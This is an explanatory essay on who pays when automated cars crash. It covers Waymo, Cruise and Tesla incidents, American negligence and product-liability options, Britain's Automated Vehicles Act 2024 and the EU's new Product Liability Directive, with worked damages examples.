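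The state's most effective power is still its control over permits. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision: the three cars in a construction closure, and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The ban came eight days before Waymo filed the federal recall, and it kept the cars away from the hazard without anyone having to find the bug first.

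None of these measures compensates victims, though a traffic violation may help a victim in court. In an ordinary California negligence case, breaking a safety rule can create a presumption that the driver was careless. Koopman notes that the Cruise taxi sped up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, although state law requires drivers to slow down. Courts have not yet decided whether a violation by software creates the same presumption against the company that runs it.

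### Dividing liability between companies

Several businesses may stand behind one driverless car, each controlling a different part of the service.

| Party | What it controls | Most likely claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator | Where and when the cars run, cleaning, maintenance and staffing | Negligence |
| Developer of the driving system | Software, sensors and testing | Design defect or negligence |
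| Vehicle maker | Brakes, steering and crash protection | Manufacturing or design defect |
| Remote staff and their employer | Advice to a confused car, and the response to a crash | Negligence, usually against the employer |

Waymo both develops the driving system and operates the taxis, which makes a claim simpler for an injured person. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber handles the fleet's logistics, but Waymo remains responsible for the driving system, according to Changing Lanes.

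Most remote staff do not drive the taxis, so they are not a straightforward replacement for the missing driver. Cruise's were contractors in Arizona. They connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and saw a video of the pedestrian on its hood, but it was already pulling over. A remote worker who could not have stopped the car should not be liable for its movement. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving at all, which would have given them both a responsibility and the means to carry it out.

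Cruise's contractors apparently knew about the dragging almost at once, but its crisis team had to work it out for itself the next morning. An operator is more clearly at fault for this communication failure, because it decides how its staff and contractors share information.

A parent company is harder to hold liable because American law generally treats a subsidiary's debts as the subsidiary's alone. A victim of an underfunded subsidiary may therefore be unable to collect from its wealthy parent. The law firm that investigated the Cruise crash had both Cruise and its parent, General Motors, as clients. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, observed that the firm's report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not describe any at General Motors.

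Lawsuits over driverless trucks are likely to have the most defendants. One company builds the truck, another supplies the "virtual driver" and a freight company runs the vehicle. Gober told FreightWaves that claimants' lawyers take a "kitchen sink approach", suing several companies along the supply chain.

Suppose a driverless truck with mud on its lidar hits a stopped car and causes $20 million in damages. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, whose software did not recognise that the sensor was blocked, 30% to the freight company for skipping a cleaning, and 20% to the truck maker for a weak washer nozzle. The developer owes $10 million, the freight company $6 million and the truck maker $4 million. To win this verdict, the victim needed experts on software, maintenance and washer nozzles, while each defendant hired its own experts to argue that the other two were at fault.

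### Should the operator always pay?

Changing Lanes, a newsletter on transport policy, proposes that states refuse a permit to any company that will not accept full liability for incidents that happen while its system is in control. In the truck example, the victim would collect the whole $20 million from one company, which could then pursue the others for their shares. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a licensed operator responsible for some driverless services. No American state has adopted the newsletter's rule. Texas began requiring permits in May 2026 but set no condition on liability.

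The newsletter also treats a company's willingness to pay for crashes as a sign that it expects few of them, since a firm with few crashes loses little by promising to pay. A regulator may be unable to judge a neural network, but can easily tell whether its maker will make that promise. A start-up with few assets can promise anything, however, so a permit would also have to require adequate insurance. Greenberg Traurig puts the minimum insurance for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona at a little over $5 million, which would not have covered the reported Cruise settlement.

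"Always" could also mean several things. Suppose the pedestrian's injuries in San Francisco had cost $10 million, of which the Nissan caused $3 million, the taxi's first impact $2 million and the dragging $5 million. If Cruise had to pay only when a careful human driver would have been liable, it would owe $5 million for the dragging, plus $2 million for the first impact if such a driver would have avoided it. If it had to pay for everything its taxi did, it would owe $7 million. If it had to pay for every injury in an incident involving its taxi, it would owe $10 million.

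The $7 million version seems the most sensible. The victim wouldn't have to argue about what a careful driver would have done, and Cruise wouldn't have to pay for harm caused by another driver. The $10 million version would be better for a victim when the other driver has disappeared, though a public fund for hit-and-run victims could compensate them more fairly.

#### Comparing the car with a careful driver

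Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a negligence rule in which a "computer driver" owes the same duty of care as a human one, and the manufacturer is liable for any breach. A claimant would only have to show that a careful person would have driven better. If a taxi failed to stop for a school bus, for example, the claimant could argue that it should have stopped without spending 18 months examining the source code. Avoiding the software inspection would make small claims affordable.

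The dragging would be an easy case under this rule, because Cruise's own investigators accepted that an attentive human would have remained stopped. The first impact is harder to judge. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was about 24 metres from the eventual point of impact. A human who saw that collision, took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have stopped in about 16 metres. But a driver looking straight ahead might have missed what happened in the next lane, and the investigators said only that some drivers would have braked or swerved.

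A human standard can also be too lenient. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its own model of an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that model is right, Waymo was not negligent once the child appeared. The family could still argue that a careful person would have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, or that a small change to the software would have prevented the collision.

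The risk-utility test in product liability law compares the vehicle with a safer design, not with a human driver, as Gober told FreightWaves. This test can sensibly coexist with negligence, which would be the less expensive route for claims about mistakes that any driver would recognise. Product liability would cover failures to use abilities that only a machine has. Negligence alone would excuse a car that detects a hazard in a tenth of a second and then waits as long as a person would before reacting.

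#### A fund paid for by manufacturers

In 2019, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in the *Virginia Law Review* that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay into a fund to compensate people for bodily injuries arising from the use of those vehicles. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would mostly give up the right to sue. American workers' compensation is based on a similar trade.

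Changing Lanes cites Abraham and Rabin in support of making the operator pay, but a shared fund can create different incentives. Suppose two manufacturers with equal fleets cause $30 million and $10 million in injuries a year, and each pays half of the total. The first could prevent $20 million of its injuries with a fix costing $12 million, but it would save only $10 million in contributions and so lose $2 million. If it paid for its own injuries, it would save $20 million and gain $8 million. A fund can avoid this problem by charging each manufacturer according to its record, but someone then has to determine which crashes each one caused.

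Abraham and Rabin would start the fund only when highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles, which in the United States means roughly 70 million. Waymo's whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When a few companies each run their own cars, making the operator pay achieves most of what the fund would, with less administration.

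### What the claims data show

Whether operators can afford to pay compensation depends on how often their cars injure people. Insurance claims show this better than crash counts, because an insurer usually pays a third party only when its customer appears to be liable. A car hit from behind at a red light adds to the crash count but rarely leads to a claim against its own insurer.

In December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re released a comparison covering 25.3 million driverless miles.

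| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's claims per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 |

The study by Waymo and Swiss Re found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Because Waymo's cars had only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be between about 72% and 99%, allowing for chance, but even 72% would be a large improvement. A bigger concern is that Waymo employees helped write the study and Waymo supplied the mileage. Swiss Re used its own claims data for the human drivers and, as an insurer, has reason to want accurate numbers, but it was Waymo's partner in the study.

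Newer figures count crashes instead of claims and come from Waymo alone. In its March 2026 update, quoted by Changing Lanes, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury, over 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025. Those miles predate the freeway incidents of 2026. They are also too few to conclude much about deaths, since human drivers in the United States average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

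Waymo's safety record does not show that other companies' driverless taxis are safe. Tesla reported 15 crashes involving its driverless taxi service in Austin over about 800,000 miles up to mid-March 2026, or one every 53,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla if its reports include bumps that a human would never report or crashes that other drivers caused. Nobody outside the company can check, because Tesla has redacted the description of every crash as confidential business information.

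At Waymo's rate of 0.08 injury claims per million miles, and an assumed average of $100,000 per claim, an operator would pay less than one cent per mile for injuries. A safe operator could therefore afford to pay the ordinary claims for everything its cars do. But a punitive award of $200 million, as in *Benavides*, would come to $1.17 per mile even if spread over all 170.7 million of Waymo's miles, and a company that had driven only a million miles would not survive it. Marchant and Lindor's fear that liability will keep out useful technology is most convincing for small operators facing such an award, which insurers in many states are not allowed to cover.

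## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In the United States, juries and private settlements have mostly decided who is responsible after an automated car crashes, while the British Parliament has tried to decide most of this in advance. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes one company responsible for each self-driving car and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the car's mistakes. An earlier statute covers compensation and requires the insurer to pay the victim first. Most of the 2024 Act was not yet in force in late 2026, so its main rules have no case law.

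The Act follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend changes to the law. They published their joint report in January 2022.

### Which cars qualify

The Act uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A car passes if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the car or the road in order to step in immediately. Driver assistance by definition requires someone to watch, so Autopilot as McGee used it in Florida would fail. The Secretary of State for Transport judges each feature for particular places and conditions, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in towns.

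Mondaq's *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles* reports that the Law Commissions' version of the test lets a car depend on a human to answer a "clear and timely" transition demand, but not to notice events outside the car. The Act's wording covers monitoring the vehicle as well as its surroundings, so it may exclude a car that relies on the human to notice a burst tyre. SAE's scheme allows such reliance at Level 3.

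### Who answers for what

| Role | Who holds it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the carmaker or the software developer | Making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take the controls but is not using them | Taking over after a transition demand, and a driver's other duties |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company that oversees journeys on which nobody has to be ready to drive | Detecting and responding to problems during the journey |

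Having one authorised entity per car deals with part of the problem of many hands, because a regulator can demand a fix without first finding out whether the carmaker or its supplier wrote the faulty code. The entity must be in good financial standing.

If an authorised car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, it commits a "traffic infraction". The Secretary of State can then order the company responsible for the car to prevent a repeat, make it compensate road users, or fine it. A single infraction is also enough to suspend or narrow the car's authorisation. None of these measures requires proof of anyone's state of mind. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* explains that the Law Commissions wanted the regulator to work with the company to prevent a recurrence.

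### The user-in-charge's immunity

While the self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorised entity is responsible. The immunity can also cover the moments after a handover. If the car has already started a dangerous manoeuvre when the human takes control, the human is liable only for driving worse than a careful and competent driver would in the circumstances.

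For every other purpose, the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver, who still needs a licence and insurance and must be sober. On this wording, the ban on hand-held phones seems to apply too, unless ministers use their power to change existing traffic law. The user-in-charge also remains responsible for unpaid tolls and for leaving the car where it isn't allowed. It is a new offence to switch on the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with ice over its sensors, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies. Anyone who tampers with the car to use the feature outside its authorised area loses the immunity.

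The immunity is a fairly direct answer to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it would not have protected the drivers in the American cases. Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be watching the road, so neither would have been a user-in-charge.

The immunity also has a practical weakness, because the accused must prove that the feature was on and that no transition demand had run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's data, which the company is likely to hold. The Act lets ministers make regulations requiring companies to record and share such data, so a fair trial may depend on how well they write them.

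### After a transition demand

A transition demand gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. The rules for authorised cars must aim to ensure that:

- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over;
- the car continues to drive itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives a second alert when the period ends;
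- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The immunity lasts until the period ends, so the driver isn't immediately responsible when the first alert sounds. Once the period ends, the person can be prosecuted as a driver unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. The accused needs only enough evidence to raise this exception, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

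The Act does not set a number of seconds for the transition period. It also makes no allowance for a driver who is out of practice, although a court could perhaps consider a difficult handover as part of "the circumstances". A later section covers whether users will keep the skill to take over.

### How safe is a careful and competent driver?

The Secretary of State must publish a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a car is safe enough. The principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The quoted phrase closely follows existing criminal law, which defines careless driving as falling below what a competent and careful driver would do.

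The Law Commissions considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted disagreed, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed the first option in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department argues that this standard is higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted.

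When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Critics make two main objections.

One objection is that the standard is too low for a machine that never gets tired and can react faster than any person. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that exceeding the international rules would delay cars that could save lives. This reply is reasonable for the first cars but will weaken as the technology improves. Ministers can raise the standard later fairly easily. The first statement needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament, but a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

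The other objection, that the phrase is vague, is harder to answer. Participants in the department's workshops found it ambiguous and tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. The department has taken the same approach. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, its ten draft principles cover matters such as vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules and other road users.

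Road deaths are too rare to show quickly whether an automated car is safe, which is a good reason to test its behaviour before it goes on sale. Great Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over about 330 billion vehicle miles, or one per 200 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than that average. That is more than three times Waymo's total by the end of 2025.

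But a behavioural test shows only how a vehicle behaves in the situations it includes. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco might have passed hundreds of ordinary tests, and few examiners would have thought to test its response to a pedestrian being thrown into its path by another car. The draft principles do not cover the handover to a human either, which the department has left to other rules.

### The insurer pays first

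Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries and most property damage, whether or not the car met the safety standard. The victim does not need to show that anyone was at fault, according to the Scottish Law Commission's summary of the joint report. The person in the driving seat can also claim from the car's insurer, whereas ordinary compulsory insurance pays nothing to a driver injured through their own bad driving.

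The victim must still prove that the car caused the accident, and lawyers describe this requirement differently. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* interprets it as requiring the car to be "at fault", but the Act uses the word "caused". Under that wording, if an automated car correctly stops for a child and a motorcyclist rides into the back of it, the motorcyclist could argue that the car was a cause of the crash, though not at fault. A court would probably still blame the motorcyclist.

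The car need only be a partial cause, and "accident" includes several accidents that are causally linked. This appears generous to victims. In the earlier example based on the Cruise crash, the pedestrian had $10 million of injuries, $3 million of it caused by the Nissan. A British victim could probably claim the full $10 million from the taxi's insurer, with a reduction for crossing against the signal. The insurer, not the victim, would then have to look for the missing Nissan driver.

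After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the carmaker. It must prove negligence or a defective product, just as the victim would have had to. The insurer therefore faces the same difficulties as the Toyota claimants, though it may see the same fault in many claims.

#### Altered software and missed updates

An insurer can limit its cover if the insured person made or knew of software changes that the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the car would be unsafe to use without it.

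These exceptions let the insurer refuse to pay the insured person for their own injuries. The insurer still pays other victims, but can then recover the money from the person responsible, as far as the policy allows. This is sensible because it penalises a careless owner without denying compensation to an injured pedestrian.

However, the rule on updates could be harsh. An owner might face a claim for hundreds of thousands of pounds after postponing a vaguely described update overnight, which is easier to excuse than ignoring a message headed "urgent safety update". Updates can also introduce faults, as Tesla's did in October 2021. The 2018 Act does not require manufacturers to label safety-critical updates clearly, and regulators should add that duty.

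### A car that misreads a junction

Suppose both Acts are fully in force, and a car is driving itself along a rural road at dusk. A hedge partly covers a give-way sign at a junction, and the software treats the car as having priority. The car pulls out and hits a cyclist who has no lights. Her injuries would justify £400,000 in damages before any reduction, but a court finds her 25% responsible.

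The car's insurer owes the cyclist £300,000. She doesn't need to see the code or find out who wrote it.

The insurer then considers a claim against the carmaker. A £1 million investigation of the software would not be worthwhile for one crash, but it would be if the insurer had paid ten similar claims and could recover £3 million. If the insurer can't prove a defect or negligence, it bears the loss and will probably charge more to insure that model.

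Failing to give way is a traffic infraction, so the regulator can order the authorised entity to correct the software. The Secretary of State could also exclude similar junctions from the authorisation until the entity fixes the software. Neither step depends on the insurer winning its claim.

The occupant's position depends on the seconds before the crash.

| What happened | Can the occupant be prosecuted for the driving? |
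|---|---|
| The car pulled out without a transition demand | No |
| The car issued a demand but pulled out before the period ended | No |
| The occupant ignored the demand, and the car drove into the junction after the period ended | Probably not, because the car should have coped safely |
| The occupant ignored the demand, and the car stopped as designed but blocked the road | Possibly, for the obstruction |
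| The occupant took over in good time and then pulled out carelessly | Yes |

A car that needs its occupant to respond in order to stay safe should not have been authorised. Although the immunity in the third case may look too lenient, since the occupant ignored a clear instruction, it puts pressure on the company to design a proper fallback. An injured occupant could also claim from the insurer, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

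### False or withheld safety information

The authorised entity knows far more about its software than the regulator does. The 2024 Act therefore makes it an offence for the entity or a licensed operator to give the Secretary of State false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold information it must provide. The offence also covers companies applying for either role. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

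An individual can be imprisoned for up to five years, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about. Prosecutors don't have to prove that accurate information would have prevented the incident. The accused has a defence to the more serious charge if they prove that the false or missing information no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

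Individuals can be guilty in three ways. A senior manager commits the offence by consenting to or conniving in it. Anyone, including a junior engineer, commits an offence by destroying or altering the information to hide the truth from the regulator. The company may also have to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company is guilty, so is that person, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions.

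A court could acquit the company and convict the nominated person, because the Act disregards the company's own defence when deciding whether that person is guilty. A company might nominate someone with too little authority to check the data, who would then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. The Act requires the person's consent, but ministers should also insist on someone senior enough to delay an application.

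These offences would have suited the case of Cruise, which left the dragging out of its crash reports. They would not cover an honest mistake in the code, and a company that reports its test results accurately commits no offence under these sections even if its car later kills someone. Engineers' personal liability for bugs is therefore largely unchanged. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes to learn from them without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in America.

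The Act creates separate offences for marketing. A business may not promote an unauthorised car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can legally drive itself. A name like "Autopilot" on a driver assistance system could be risky under that rule. Oddly, the Act is stricter about advertising than about safety data. Directors can be guilty of the marketing offences through neglect alone, whereas a senior manager who neglects safety information is guilty only if they are also the nominated person.

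### What applies in late 2026

The official text of the 2024 Act, which records changes up to 12 June 2026, shows how little had started.

| Provision | Status |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays first (2018 Act) | In force since April 2021, but only for cars on a government list |
| Offences of tampering with a car's software or installing unsuitable software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
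| Authorisation, the company roles and the information offences | Not in force |
| User-in-charge immunity | Not in force |
| Offence of confusing marketing | Not in force |

The permits allow trials of taxi-like and bus-like services before the full scheme starts. In London, the government grants the permit, but Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must consent. If TfL does not reply within six weeks, it is considered to have consented. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should have the licensing power itself. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's more complex roads.

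On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first paid service without using the new permit. Wayve's software drives the cars, with a licensed driver behind the wheel. TfL had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The cars run under ordinary private hire rules, so the driver must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible throughout (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). No operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

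The driver in a Wayve car therefore has much the same job as Vasquez had in Tempe, but lacks the immunity of a user-in-charge. A victim cannot rely on the insurer-pays-first rule, because it covers only cars that nobody needs to monitor. If the software made the car swerve too suddenly for the driver to react, the driver would probably not be negligent, and the victim might have to prove a case against the companies.

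When the consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, the careful-and-competent standard was still a proposal. The government plans to put the principles to Parliament in 2027, according to Musa's *UK government unveils 10 draft safety principles for self-driving vehicle authorization*. It cannot authorise any car until both Houses have approved them, and in June it had not yet consulted on the details of the authorisation process. Ministers have said they aim to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

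## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

In Britain, an insurer that has compensated the victim of a self-driving car must still prove negligence or a defect to recover the money from the carmaker. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which sets rules on strict product liability, makes a defect easier to prove, both for injured people and for insurers that take over their claims. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so an injured person sues under the national law that implements it.

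### What the 1985 rules left uncertain

The 1985 directive already imposed strict liability, but it was written for physical goods. It defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity, and did not mention software. A car sold with a bug in its factory software could still count as a defective car. It was unclear whether software supplied separately, such as an update sent over a phone network, counted as a product, and whether the company that wrote it could be liable. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice, and a software supplier could argue that code is also information rather than a physical product.

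Timing was a bigger obstacle, because a producer could escape strict liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went into circulation. A carmaker could have used that defence for a fault introduced by a software update, such as Tesla's October 2021 update.

heise online's *Update for liability law* explains that, after Germany's reform, it no longer matters whether a physical part or a faulty line of code caused the damage. For cars, that slightly overstates the change, which matters most for updates and for software suppliers.

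### Liability for updates and learning

The new directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over a network, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. A digital service that a product needs in order to work counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it. One example in the preamble is live traffic data for a navigation system, so a live map feed for an automated car would probably count too.

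A company can be liable without selling cars because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a business that develops a product for its own use. That definition would cover a driverless taxi company that builds its own driving system.

The most important change is the concept of "manufacturer's control". A product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the company can supply updates, itself or through someone else. During that time, the company cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect, or a lack of updates needed for safety, arose after the sale.

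The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, however, and its preamble discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity. Suppose a carmaker never updates its older cars to recognise a new type of road sign. The carmaker will cite the preamble to argue that it is not liable. The claimant has the better argument, because the article itself is not limited to cybersecurity, and a preamble can help to interpret an EU law but cannot override it.

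Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. These provisions will probably matter less for cars than it seems, because carmakers generally train their neural networks centrally and send them out as updates.

### When a car is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider what the general public is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expected. The test resembles the American consumer-expectation test and is just as hard to apply to a trained neural network.

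European claimants would have an advantage in a case like *Benavides v. Tesla*. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, and the directive's preamble gives a machine user's lack of concentration as an example. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Tesla would gain less from a manual that confined Autosteer to highways. Tesla could still argue that ignoring 23 lockouts was unreasonable misuse. The preamble does not mention loss of skill, but a claimant could argue that an out-of-practice fallback driver is just as foreseeable as a distracted one.

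A product is not defective solely because a better version exists, whether the manufacturer released that version before or after it. Courts can consider a recall as evidence of a defect, but a recall does not create a presumption of one. This is sensible, because a manufacturer might delay fixes if it feared they would be used against it.

### Access to the evidence

A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can restrict who sees a document to protect trade secrets, and can order a company to present technical evidence in an easily understandable form. Robyn Wilson-Wolf, who said her Tesla's touchscreen had frozen, might have obtained more data under these rules than the New York court allowed her. She would still have had to rule out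 the ice as the cause.

The duty to disclose applies only to the parties in the case, and national law decides what third parties must hand over. When a supplier holds some of the code, as Denso did in Toyota's case, a European claimant would be wise to sue both the carmaker and the supplier. The directive also does not require a carmaker to keep every old version of a neural network, so a company that deleted the weights before anyone complained may have nothing to disclose.

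National laws differ here as well. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its records, while Finland's draft lets them decide only how the company presents existing evidence.

### When the court presumes a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In five situations, the court presumes one or two of these unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

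| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

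The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A car that accelerates into a wall by itself might qualify, but a network that gives a pedestrian in dark clothes a score of 0.46 probably would not.

Failing to equip a product with legally required logs counts as a breach of safety rules. A carmaker that did this today would face a presumption of a defect, whereas Toyota could benefit from the missing record in *Bookout*.

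The presumption in the last row of the table matters most for trained networks. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity. Claimants do not have to explain how the system works or prove that their difficulties are excessive, but they must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. Courts in many member states normally require a high degree of probability, so the presumption moves them closer to the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts use.

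Manufacturers can reasonably object to presuming both the defect and the causal link. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the car was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the crash. The chance that a defect caused the crash is then 60% × 60% = 36%, yet the claimant could win. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption and usually has the best evidence to do it. The rule is therefore tolerable if the manufacturer kept good records, but harsher if the evidence was lost through no fault of its own.

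According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties". This could conflict with the directive, which generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

### What the manufacturer can still argue

In its defence, a manufacturer can show that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, or that the injured person was partly at fault. A third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, which was also true under the 1985 rules. Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensatory damages in *Benavides*, instead of its 33% share, and could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of what Tesla was ordered to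 pay.

The manufacturer can also use the "development risk defence" if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The benchmark is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. According to the preamble, this knowledge is judged over the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers reveal a flaw in a common type of network two years after a car's sale, a carmaker that can still update the car will struggle to defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the flaw when the car was sold. The article's wording is less clear, so carmakers may argue that only knowledge at the time of sale counts.

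This defence should rarely work for a trained network. If the network performs poorly on wet evenings, testing it on pictures of wet evenings will reveal the weakness. A carmaker might have a better chance with a bizarre event, such as another car throwing a pedestrian into the autonomous vehicle's path, but an engineer could have simulated even that.

A German case also suggests that the defence requires more than an unpredictable error. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because the industry knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if no inspection would find them all. Engineers likewise know that neural networks sometimes make strange mistakes.

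Member states that already deny the defence may continue to do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Others can remove it only for specific categories of product and in the public interest, after giving the Commission up to six months to comment. A government could therefore try to remove it for automated cars alone.

Finland plans to continue without the defence. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some of them make exceptions to it. Reed Smith describes exceptions for genetic engineering products in Germany and certain medicines in Hungary, which do not affect cars.

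### A pedestrian hit after an overnight update

Suppose a carmaker sends its cars an overnight update in 2028 with a new version of the pedestrian-detection network, retrained by a software supplier. The next evening, one of the cars is driving itself in the rain when it hits a pedestrian without braking. She did nothing wrong, and her injuries justify €600,000 in damages. Tests later show that the new version misses 60 of every 1,000 pedestrians on wet evenings, up from 15 with the previous version.

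Every car received the same bug, but her rights depend on when this particular car first went on the EU market.

| | Car placed on the market in November 2026 | Car placed on the market in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against the carmaker | Strict liability probably fails because the car was sound when first sold, so she must prove negligence | The carmaker is strictly liable for a defect in the update |
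| Claim against the supplier | She must persuade the court that the update is a product, or prove negligence | The supplier is strictly liable as the maker of a defective component |
| Access to evidence | Depends on national procedure | Both companies must disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible |
| Proof of defect and cause | The usual national standard, often a high degree of probability | A likely defect or cause is enough if full proof is excessively difficult |

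If the companies kept the camera recording and both versions of the network, her experts can run the recording through each version. Suppose the old version scores her at 0.58 and the new one at 0.46, and the car brakes only at 0.5 or above. Without the update, the car would have braked, so she can probably prove causation even under the old standard.

If the recording is lost, she has to rely on the test results. Of every 60 pedestrians the new version misses, the old version would have missed at most 15. The chance that the old version would have detected her is therefore at least:

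(60 − 15) / 60 = 75%

A court that requires a high degree of probability might reject her claim at 75%. Under the presumption, 75% should count as likely.

She must also show that the car was defective, and she cannot do this just by pointing out that the old version was better. Her best argument is that nobody expects a car to miss one pedestrian in 17 when it rains. The carmaker could reply that human drivers also miss pedestrians in the rain, or that the new version prevents other crashes. It would need good data to support that reply, which it should have if it tested the update properly.

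If both companies are liable, she can claim the whole €600,000 from either. If the supplier is bankrupt, the carmaker must pay everything. Otherwise, the carmaker can try to recover money from the supplier, though a small software firm can protect itself by persuading the carmaker to waive its right of recovery in their contract. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the carmaker's design or instructions, for example if the carmaker set the braking threshold at 0.5 after the supplier had designed the network for 0.4.

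### What the directive leaves out

A person harmed by a product has no claim under the directive unless the product was defective. Suppose a child runs out five metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 40 km/h. Even if the car brakes instantly and firmly, it needs almost nine metres to stop. If it braked that way and had been travelling at a sensible speed, it is probably not defective, and the child's family would have to claim under other national rules, such as the German law that makes a vehicle's keeper liable without fault. The directive also excludes damage to the defective car itself and to property used only for work, so the owner of a delivery van could not use it to claim for a dented door.

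Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who writes a free image-recognition library is therefore not liable under the directive. A carmaker that builds the library into a car is liable for defects in the library, so an injured pedestrian can still claim compensation from the defendant most able to pay.

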